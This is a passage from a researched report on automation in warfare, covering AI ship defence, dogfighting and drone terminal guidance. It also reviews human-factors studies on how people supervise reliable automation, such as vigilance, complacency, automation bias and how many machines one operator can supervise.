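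Navies publish little about how often such systems hit. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile, fired from Yemen, that had come within about a mile of the ship, but a hit rate can't be calculated from one success. The case for automatic ship defence rests mainly on timing, which is a convincing argument by itself. If approval takes longer than the missile's flight, a ship that must wait for it can't fire in time, however good the officer's judgement.

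Speed does not help when the system picks the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

### Air combat

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest of simulated dogfights (close-range air combat). A program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to the website Artificial Weapons. The conditions favoured the program because it received exact data on its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training.

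DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots who can switch the AI off. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the programme made 21 test flights and put the AI against a human pilot in another F-16, but that the Air Force did not disclose who won. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The tests showed that an AI could dogfight safely in a real jet, but not whether it would beat a good pilot there as it had in simulation.

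These flights took place in 2022 and 2023, and AI now flies mock dogfights routinely, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026. The next step is combat beyond visual range, in which fighters find each other with sensors and fire missiles from tens of kilometres away. This is harder to automate because the sensor data are incomplete and a decision may take a minute or more to show results, whereas in a dogfight every movement of the stick changes the geometry.

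In mid-2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German AI company Helsing had an AI agent trained in simulation fly a Gripen E fighter in combat trials beyond visual range, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. The X-62A has practised parts of this kind of combat separately. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown the aircraft through manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. In April, the aircraft used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target over eight flights.

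An intercept exercise tests whether the AI can use a real sensor to find its way to another aircraft, which the 2020 contest skipped, but not whether it can beat an opponent who is trying to win. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot in the cockpit who could take back control with a switch. The agency's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far to trust it.

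The Air Force is also developing uncrewed fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed ones. *FQ-44A Fury* (Karaiosifidis, 2026) reports that two Anduril FQ-44As flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under AI control for the first time on 26 October 2026. Earlier that year, a prototype, the YFQ-44A, fired its first air-to-air missile at a virtual target. An Anduril executive told TWZ that the company's software received the target's track and an operator then ordered the aircraft to engage it.

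According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons", but a general quoted in it says they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if a person authorises the shot and the aircraft works out how to take it.

### Guiding a drone through jamming

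In Ukraine, the pilot of a small explosive drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera. Jammers flood the radio link with noise, and the drone crashes or drifts off course. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable targets. Pilots therefore tend to lose the link in the final approach, when they need it most. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

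Automatic terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. In a module that a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, demonstrated to CSIS, one algorithm then follows the target's image while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The drone no longer needs the radio link. According to CSIS, the average range for recognising a target in combat is 1 km, so a pilot can often lock on before the drone reaches the jammer.

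The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse where Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. A third drone, a Bumblebee with automatic guidance, lost its link during the dive but kept flying and hit the warehouse wall.

CSIS puts the success rate of drone attacks at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Crews using it need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits those percentages. But the figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers rather than from a trial in which both kinds of drone attacked the same targets. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, although its ranges imply an increase of between three and a half and eight times.

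Automatic guidance has less of an advantage over good pilots. CSIS's interviewees said that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* cites a Ukrainian official who gave the same range in 2024 for manually flown drones in general. The "over 70%" hit rate for the Bumblebee that DroneXL (2026) quotes comes from a sales pamphlet. In Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a Forbes article, developers claim 80 per cent for automatic guidance, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit says that a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment can match it. He had tried the technology a couple of times and found that it needed a target that stood out from its background. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons were less accurate than those under skilled human control.

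These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a piloted drone has to succeed twice:

hit rate = chance that the link survives × chance of a hit if it does

Euromaidan Press reports that jamming brings down at least half of these drones. A pilot who would hit 80 per cent of targets over a clear link would then hit at most 40 per cent. Automatic guidance that hits 70 per cent of the targets it locks onto would still hit about 70 per cent, provided the pilot locks on outside the jamming. The machine can therefore hit more often than a skilled pilot even if it steers less well. Automatic guidance also helps novices most, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

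Ukraine also protects the link by running it through a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones rose from about a fifth of those the National Guard uses to 70 per cent. The cable keeps jamming from breaking the link but leaves the steering to the pilot, so its popularity suggests that broken links were a bigger problem than the pilots' aim.

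Automatic guidance has nevertheless spread quickly. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and drones that attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front in 2026. In September, a defence source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such model in three months, mostly with AI guidance (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Purchases on that scale show only that the drones are worth their price.

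### What the successes share

Most of these tasks, such as carrier landing, are what Cummings calls skill-based control, in which a machine with good sensors keeps correcting a measured error. Everyone also agrees on what counts as success in these tasks. The last row of the table applies the same test to recognising a lawful target.

| Task | Error that the machine corrects | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
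| Avoiding the ground | Predicted path comes too close to the terrain | The jet does not crash |
| Close-in ship defence | Rounds pass to one side of the missile | The missile does not reach the ship |
| Dogfighting | Nose points away from the opponent | The jet gets into a firing position first |
| Terminal guidance | Target drifts from the centre of the image | The drone hits what the pilot marked |
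| Recognising a lawful target | No signal during the attack shows that the choice was wrong | Lawyers may disagree even afterwards |

Combat beyond visual range fits the pattern less well than dogfighting does, and AI has demonstrated less there so far. The pattern also leaves out the operator's situation. In ship defence the officer has too little time, and under jamming the pilot has no picture. In those cases, the machine's advantage comes as much from its position as from its skill.

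Recognising objects is a sensing task, and machines are getting better at it. CSIS describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR that locks onto targets from 1 km away and sorts what it detects into types such as infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars. A commander must also decide whether a target may lawfully be attacked. The law of war allows attacks on enemy fighters but protects civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An object's type doesn't settle the matter, because a civilian car may be carrying soldiers or a family, and the label "infantry" fits both a man who is advancing and one who is trying to surrender. Even when the target is legitimate, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, which a camera cannot measure.

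Better sensors might pick up a white flag or a child in the back seat of a vehicle, and a machine that never tires might notice such things more often than an exhausted pilot with a grainy picture. But the enemy also tries to deceive sensors. CSIS credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, yet lists inflatable tanks, false artillery positions, fog, and dense cities among the most pressing problems for target recognition.

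Terminal guidance can also move the aim away from the point a person chose. A Ukrainian pilot called Mex said that the software has learned to recognize cars and motorcycles, and that if he places his mark slightly away from a car, it shifts the mark to the car (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). This helps if he was aiming at the car, but it is dangerous if he meant to hit something beside it.

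Feedback is the hardest part to supply. Auto GCAS's designers can count crashes, but the drone that hit the warehouse destroyed itself, and nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers. If nobody inspects the site, a strike on the wrong people can enter the records as a hit, and software trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake.

Some targets are much easier to judge. A missile diving at a warship is always a lawful target, and a tank firing from an open field nearly always is, so recognising the object almost answers the legal question. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) calls automatic target recognition routine in Ukraine, but says no one has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself. Judging is harder when the target is a person, or a vehicle whose status depends on what its occupants are doing. People also make mistakes about such targets, and nobody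 scores their judgements reliably either. A navy can compare a pilot's landings with a computer's by their distance from the aim point, but no army has an equivalent measure for decisions about whom it may lawfully kill.

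## Why do people supervise reliable automation badly?

When a machine does a task better than a person, the person's remaining job is often to catch the machine's mistakes. Hawley and colleagues group the usual problems with this job into decaying skill and loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Stress and overload can destroy it, and so can a quiet watch on which almost nothing goes wrong.

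### Long watches and boredom

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar missed more echoes the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a blank clock face. A pointer moved round it one step a second, but 12 times in each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and people pressed a key when they saw this happen. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported that they missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each of the next three. Anyone paying attention could see a double jump, so poor eyesight does not explain the misses.

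Researchers have since found the same decline in people watching for computer intrusions, driving semi-automated trains and overseeing industrial plants. Some think it happens because sustained attention is tiring, others because monotony lets the mind wander. Caution may also explain part of the decline, because people who have learned that signals are rare want more evidence before they respond.

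In a 2006 US Air Force study of shift work on the Predator drone, 92 per cent of pilots reported moderate to total boredom. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had 30 volunteers each spend four hours supervising several simulated vehicles that needed little help. The volunteers were distracted for almost half of that time. The top scorer paid the most attention, but the next-best performers scored nearly as well despite being distracted about 30 per cent of the time, so some distraction on a dull watch may do little harm. The simulation could not show what happens when the only important event of a shift occurs while the operator is distracted.

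### Complacency

Complacency means checking automation less than its real reliability warrants. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three jobs on one screen. Participants manually kept a drifting target symbol in the centre of its window and balanced fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four meters and corrected any that drifted. They had ten seconds to catch each meter drift the computer missed. The computer caught 14 of the 16 drifts in every ten-minute block for some participants, caught nine for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest.

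People whose computer alternated between high and low reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the drifts that it missed. People whose computer performed steadily relaxed and caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 drifts (missing an eighth) or nine (missing nearly half). When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

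Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with a total of 40 people. The difference between steady and changing automation appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when people had other tasks. When they only had to watch the meters, they caught failures very efficiently. In a later experiment with 12 people, researchers moved the meters to the centre of the screen, and participants with steady automation still monitored it badly. Complacency therefore seems to depend mainly on how people divide their attention. A soldier who watches only one display may avoid it, at least for half an hour, though Mackworth's results suggest the soldier would do worse over a longer watch.

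A missed failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray pointed out that someone with several tasks has to look away from each at times, and would miss some faults even with ideally timed glances. To show complacency, an experimenter must compare how often a person looked with how often they should have. The meter experiments show that steady automation makes people miss more failures, but they do not establish how often people should have checked.

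Complacency is easy to find outside the laboratory. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, about testing the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. McNeill had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

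### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows the automation's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students did a simplified flying task for a little over an hour. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice about six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid was fallible but the gauges were always right.

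| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of six | 3.9 | No recommendations |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused many errors but still improved the overall score. It raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled properly and lowered it by about 52 points on the 12 it mishandled. If those effects held at other error rates, the aid would lower overall accuracy only when it mishandled more than about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but on a weapon console, one wrongly accepted recommendation to fire could outweigh many small improvements.

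The students underrated the aid, estimating that it was about 82 per cent reliable when it was right 94 per cent of the time by the researchers' measure. Yet they followed nearly two-thirds of its wrong recommendations. Telling crews to distrust their equipment may therefore achieve little unless they also check it. In a follow-up by the same research group, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second soldier at the console may not catch what the first one misses.

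Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. So if an operator sincerely says after an accident that the instruments confirmed the computer's advice, that is weak evidence that they did.

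The newest research concerns AI that explains its advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews studies from fields such as healthcare and law. Explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often do not make their decisions more accurate. Romeo and Conti recommend designs that get people to verify the advice themselves, since people who put more effort into checking were less likely to accept bad advice.

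### Taking over after a failure

Even after noticing a failure, a person who has been watching rather than controlling may take over slowly or wrongly. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, helped people choose routes at several levels of automation. When the system failed, people who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide. They lost less awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely occurred because people had passively received answers instead of actively working them out.

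People may notice little of what a machine does for them, even over short periods. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, a computer took over one of three tasks for ten minutes at a time and made occasional small mistakes. Afterwards, people reported noticing half of its mistakes in steering, 40 per cent in monitoring the meters and a quarter in managing the fuel. Yet they took each task back without any lasting drop in performance. Regular turns at manual control may therefore protect people from the out-of-the-loop problem, although ten minutes is very short compared with a soldier's watch.

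### Mode confusion

Even an alert supervisor can experience mode confusion, a false belief about what state the automation is in or what it will do next. Endsley lists a possible example from 1992, when an Airbus A320 crashed on approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as they intended.

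For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour in a full flight simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and heading much more than the labels that show which mode the automation is in. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they read the label correctly but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft.

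The evidence for mode confusion is stronger than much of the evidence for complacency because it comes from experienced professionals in realistic conditions. The F/A-18 pilot who died after resetting his flight controls similarly did not know how the computer had set his rudder. A weapon's mode can determine whether it needs a person's approval to fire. If a Patriot crew believed their battery was in semi-automatic mode when it was in automatic, they would be waiting for a request for approval while the battery fired.

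### Loss of skill

Someone who takes over from a machine also needs to be able to do its work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan its instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

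Navy landing grades suggest that some handling skills fade faster. Carrier pilots seemed to decline to their worst within about 40 days of their last landing at sea, perhaps because a carrier landing demands much finer control than ordinary flying. Casner's result is more worrying for an air-defence crew. Pressing the launch button takes little practice, but working out from raw data whether a track is a missile or a friendly aircraft takes the kind of thinking that Casner's pilots had lost.

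In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the fall.

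### Why better automation makes the remaining failures harder to catch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because people do it unreliably, then rely on those same people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. As the automation improves and fails less often, people expect failures less, get less practice at dealing with them and have less reason to pay attention.

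Even a perfectly rational supervisor would catch a smaller share of rare failures. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives the rule for when to intervene. If p is the share of events in which the automation fails, the supervisor should step in when

likelihood of the evidence if it has failed ÷ likelihood if it has not > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a missed failure)

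As p falls, the right-hand side rises, so the supervisor needs stronger evidence. The table assumes that a failure shifts a display's readings by three standard deviations on average and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Failures per 10,000 events | Share that the supervisor catches | Failures missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 78% | About 220 |
| 100 | 49% | About 50 |
| 1 | 6% | About 1 |

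Better automation still leaves far fewer uncaught failures in total, so the table doesn't justify making machines less reliable. But it shows that a person who was a valuable check on poor automation may add almost nothing to the safety of very good automation. If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention, as it well might be with a weapon, the supervisor should be quicker to step in and would catch about half of the rarest failures. The supervisor would also intervene needlessly about 25 times for each failure caught, and a crew that stopped the machine that often without need might soon become reluctant to stop it.

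Reliable systems also give operators less practice at handling failures. The Patriot operators whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years on the system. An operator with that much experience who spent 500 hours a year at the console would have about a 94 per cent chance of having seen at least one failure if the system failed at random once every 500 hours on average. The chance would be only about 25 per cent if it failed once every 5,000 hours. The more reliable system is better until it fails, but most operators would then be facing a failure for the first time. Simulators can provide the missing practice, but crews in an exercise expect something to go wrong, unlike crews at the end of a quiet night.

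### How much performance the trade-off costs

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare highly automated systems to tall trees, which fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) They argue that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that combined rank correlations from 18 experiments. These correlations measure how consistently performance changed as automation increased, but not by how much. A value of +1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that it got worse with every increase. The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, with a correlation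 of −0.29.

People's performance after a breakdown seemed to drop sharply when automation went from helping them understand a situation to helping them choose what to do. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, more automation correlated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.68) and worse performance after it broke down (−0.90). The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. If the boundary is real, though, a person who approves targets recommended by a computer may have lost much of the understanding needed to take over, because the computer is already helping to choose the action.

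Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among professionals and did not find it. Licensed crews ran procedures with different amounts of computer help in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Crews with more automation handled plant faults no worse and, by one measure, had better situation awareness.

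Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The fault was a valve that failed to close, while the computer support kept working, so the study did not show what happens when the support fails. It also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference. The operators reported feeling further out of the loop with more automation. These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge, evidence that the trade-off exists in real control rooms is still missing. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results from simple systems can predict performance in complex ones at all, because nobody can foresee everything a complex system will do from its parts.

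The laboratory evidence has other weaknesses. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, writes that researchers established the classic effects only in trained operators in narrow domains. Even that training was often slight, since 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included students and only three used experts. Students have no career at stake and know little about how the equipment should behave, so they may do worse than soldiers. But they also have not spent years watching a system work properly, and a session of an hour or two gives them little time to stop expecting trouble.

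Laboratory experiments probably overestimate how well people supervise reliable automation, because the automation in them fails so often. In the meter experiments, the more reliable computer missed two faults every ten minutes, and the students' flying aid went wrong about once every five and a half minutes. An operator who sees a failure once in several years has much less reason to look for one. Driving studies come closer to everyday use, but their results conflict. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies in which drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others in which they did not.

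The systems in the early studies of automation bias followed fixed rules and always gave the same output for the same input (Macnamara, 2026). AI systems adapt to new inputs, and many imitate expert judgement, which may make people more inclined to believe them. Supervisors could learn how a fixed system behaved, but experience with an adaptive one may not help them predict its next mistake.

Researchers cannot easily run an experiment in which a professional crew faces its first serious automation failure after years of reliable operation. Most of what they know about that situation comes from accident investigations, which seldom record the failures that crews caught in time.

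## What do stress, overload and confusion do to a human-machine team?

Supervisors also fail when too much happens at once. They have less time for each decision, and stress makes them use it less effectively. A busy operator may overlook a machine that needs help, and the problem may be harder to fix by the time anyone notices.

### What stress does to a crew

People who are short of time use less information and consider fewer options. Chen and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Mosier and other researchers in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most noticeable cues and neglected others. In another experiment, people redirecting missiles under time pressure often chose an adequate missile when a better one was available. That can be sensible, since looking for the best missile takes time. The pilots' behaviour is more worrying,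 because they had the information they needed and did not use it.

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe how experienced naval officers coped with crowded, ambiguous scenarios in a simulated ship's combat centre. Some fixated on one task, and some held on to their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Officers also confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Confusing track numbers is especially dangerous because an officer can make the right decision and then apply it to the wrong aircraft.

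Stress also changes how a crew needs to talk. Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, distinguishes explicit coordination, in which people ask each other for information and wait for answers, from implicit coordination, in which they anticipate what a colleague needs and supply it unasked. Explicit coordination works well when there is time, but crews under pressure do better with implicit coordination because every question interrupts somebody. Implicit coordination works only if everyone understands the situation the same way, though, and a quiet crew may not notice that two members disagree about which aircraft is the threat. In Morrison and colleagues' simulations, about a fifth of what crews said was clarification, such as checking which track somebody meant.

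Observers of naval exercises found that when tactical information became unreliable, crews often delayed decisions and ignored other sources that could have helped them.

All this evidence comes from simulators and exercises, where participants face heavy workloads and unclear information but don't expect to die. The effects may be larger in combat, but researchers cannot safely measure them there.

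### The Navy's training and displays

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One part developed training and the other developed displays.

Green, a naval officer, analysed a training experiment with six five-person teams of students at the Naval Postgraduate School. Each team fought two simulated air-defence scenarios, one more stressful than the other, before the training and two more after it. Two teams served as a control group. The other four learned to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to help. Their tactical action officers, who direct the fight, also gave regular summaries of the situation, so their teammates had to speak only when they saw something that did not fit.

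Green concluded that the training significantly affected team performance. The level of stress had no conclusive effect, perhaps because there were too few teams or because the harder scenarios were not stressful enough. The experiment is therefore better evidence for team training in general than for its ability to protect a crew against stress.

Johnston and Paris list three kinds of training that improved performance in the programme's experiments: stress exposure, team leadership and critical thinking. In stress exposure training, people learn how they are likely to react to stress and how to cope, then practise under gradually increasing pressure.

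The display designers began by studying how officers decide. In 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was happening, officers matched events to something they had seen before. In 12 per cent, they built a story to explain events that fitted no familiar pattern. The designers therefore made a display showing each aircraft's recent path in height and distance, with an arrow to indicate whether it was climbing or descending, so officers no longer had to remember this. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track and the assumptions behind it. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

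Eight expert teams then each worked through two scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a scenario and more often defended themselves in time against imminent threats. They also talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask each other for basic data. Late in a scenario, the display made no difference to how many critical contacts they identified, possibly because the threats had become obvious by then.

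These results from real experts are encouraging, but the published measures concern finding and countering threats. A display that helps a crew act sooner is an improvement only if the crew also picks the right target. The officers believed that the list of evidence would help them avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft, but the published results do not include how often they attacked such aircraft.

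### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at once. The usual formula, which the researchers Olsen and Goodrich proposed for ground robots, depends on two times:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it to that level. If a vehicle runs safely by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can help three others during those 60 seconds and so manage four vehicles in all.

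If the situation becomes confusing and each vehicle needs 40 seconds of attention, fan-out falls to 2.5. An operator who was just keeping up with four vehicles now has 160 seconds of work every 100 seconds, so the backlog grows until some vehicles go without help.

The formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and that no two vehicles need help at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting:

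fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise the vehicle needs help.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 60 s | 20 s | None | 4 |
| Each problem takes twice as long to solve | 60 s | 40 s | None | 2.5 |
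| The operator reaches each vehicle 20 seconds late | 60 s | 20 s | 20 s | 2.5 |
| Both | 60 s | 40 s | 20 s | 2 |

A wait of 20 seconds is quite likely even with an attentive operator. If each of the four vehicles runs for an average of 60 seconds before needing help, the operator takes an average of 20 seconds to help it, and both times vary randomly, queueing theory gives an average wait of about 21 seconds.

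Fan-out also leaves the operator no spare time. Four vehicles that each need 20 seconds of attention in every 80 fill all 80 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Three vehicles would keep the operator busy 75 per cent of the time, so by that standard the operator should have only two.

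### Experiments with missiles, drones and robots

Crews could not redirect older Tomahawk cruise missiles after launch, but they can give the later Tactical Tomahawk a new target in flight. To find out how many missiles one person could handle, Cummings and Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel monitor 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles on a map, send them to urgent new targets and answer questions in a chat window. Performance fell on three objective measures with 16 missiles, so the real limit was lower than the 16 that Chen and colleagues report. The results also supported the 70 per cent threshold. A similar test with 42 University of Virginia students did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance, so no exact limit is well established.

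Chat messages can distract operators from more urgent work. Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and chat came last. Many still answered every message before dealing with an urgent target. Those who were still answering ten seconds after an alert tended to have lower overall scores, though the correlation was modest (−0.29) and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it in advance. She also cites a 1987 airline crash in which air traffic control interrupted the crew during a checklist. The crew never finished it, tried to take off with the wrong flap setting, and 154 people died.

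Drones that need routes and firing decisions demand more attention than missiles already on their way. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. The lowest level showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. At the third level, the computer also marked upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Everyone did one half-hour session with seven events that required replanning and another with 13.

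Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula for the harder session, predicted capacity fell by 36 per cent at the highest level of automation and by up to 67 per cent at lower levels.

People at the third level struggled most in the harder session. They became absorbed in the computer's suggestions for future busy periods and overlooked drones that needed immediate help, so a tool meant to manage their workload added to it. The result is a warning to designers, but with only three people at each level, the experiment can't reliably rank the four designs. It also measured delays, which provide little evidence of how often a hurried operator would have approved the wrong target.

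Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formulas more directly. Twelve people, mostly students, used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. Teams of six or eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they went deeper into the maze, and they lost more robots than teams of two or four. The best team size was between four and six robots.

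None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently gave that answer. The simple formula failed because neglect time depends on the operator's habits as well as on the machine. People with only two robots kept adjusting the robots' routes, so the measured neglect time was short and the formula predicted that they could not handle many more. With eight robots, the same people left each one alone for longer. Adding waiting time made the predictions more consistent but too low.

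Fan-out still helps explain why confusion can suddenly overwhelm an operator, but nobody should set the size of a real crew by the formula alone. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one person controlled from one to 12 drones, depending on how automated the drones were.

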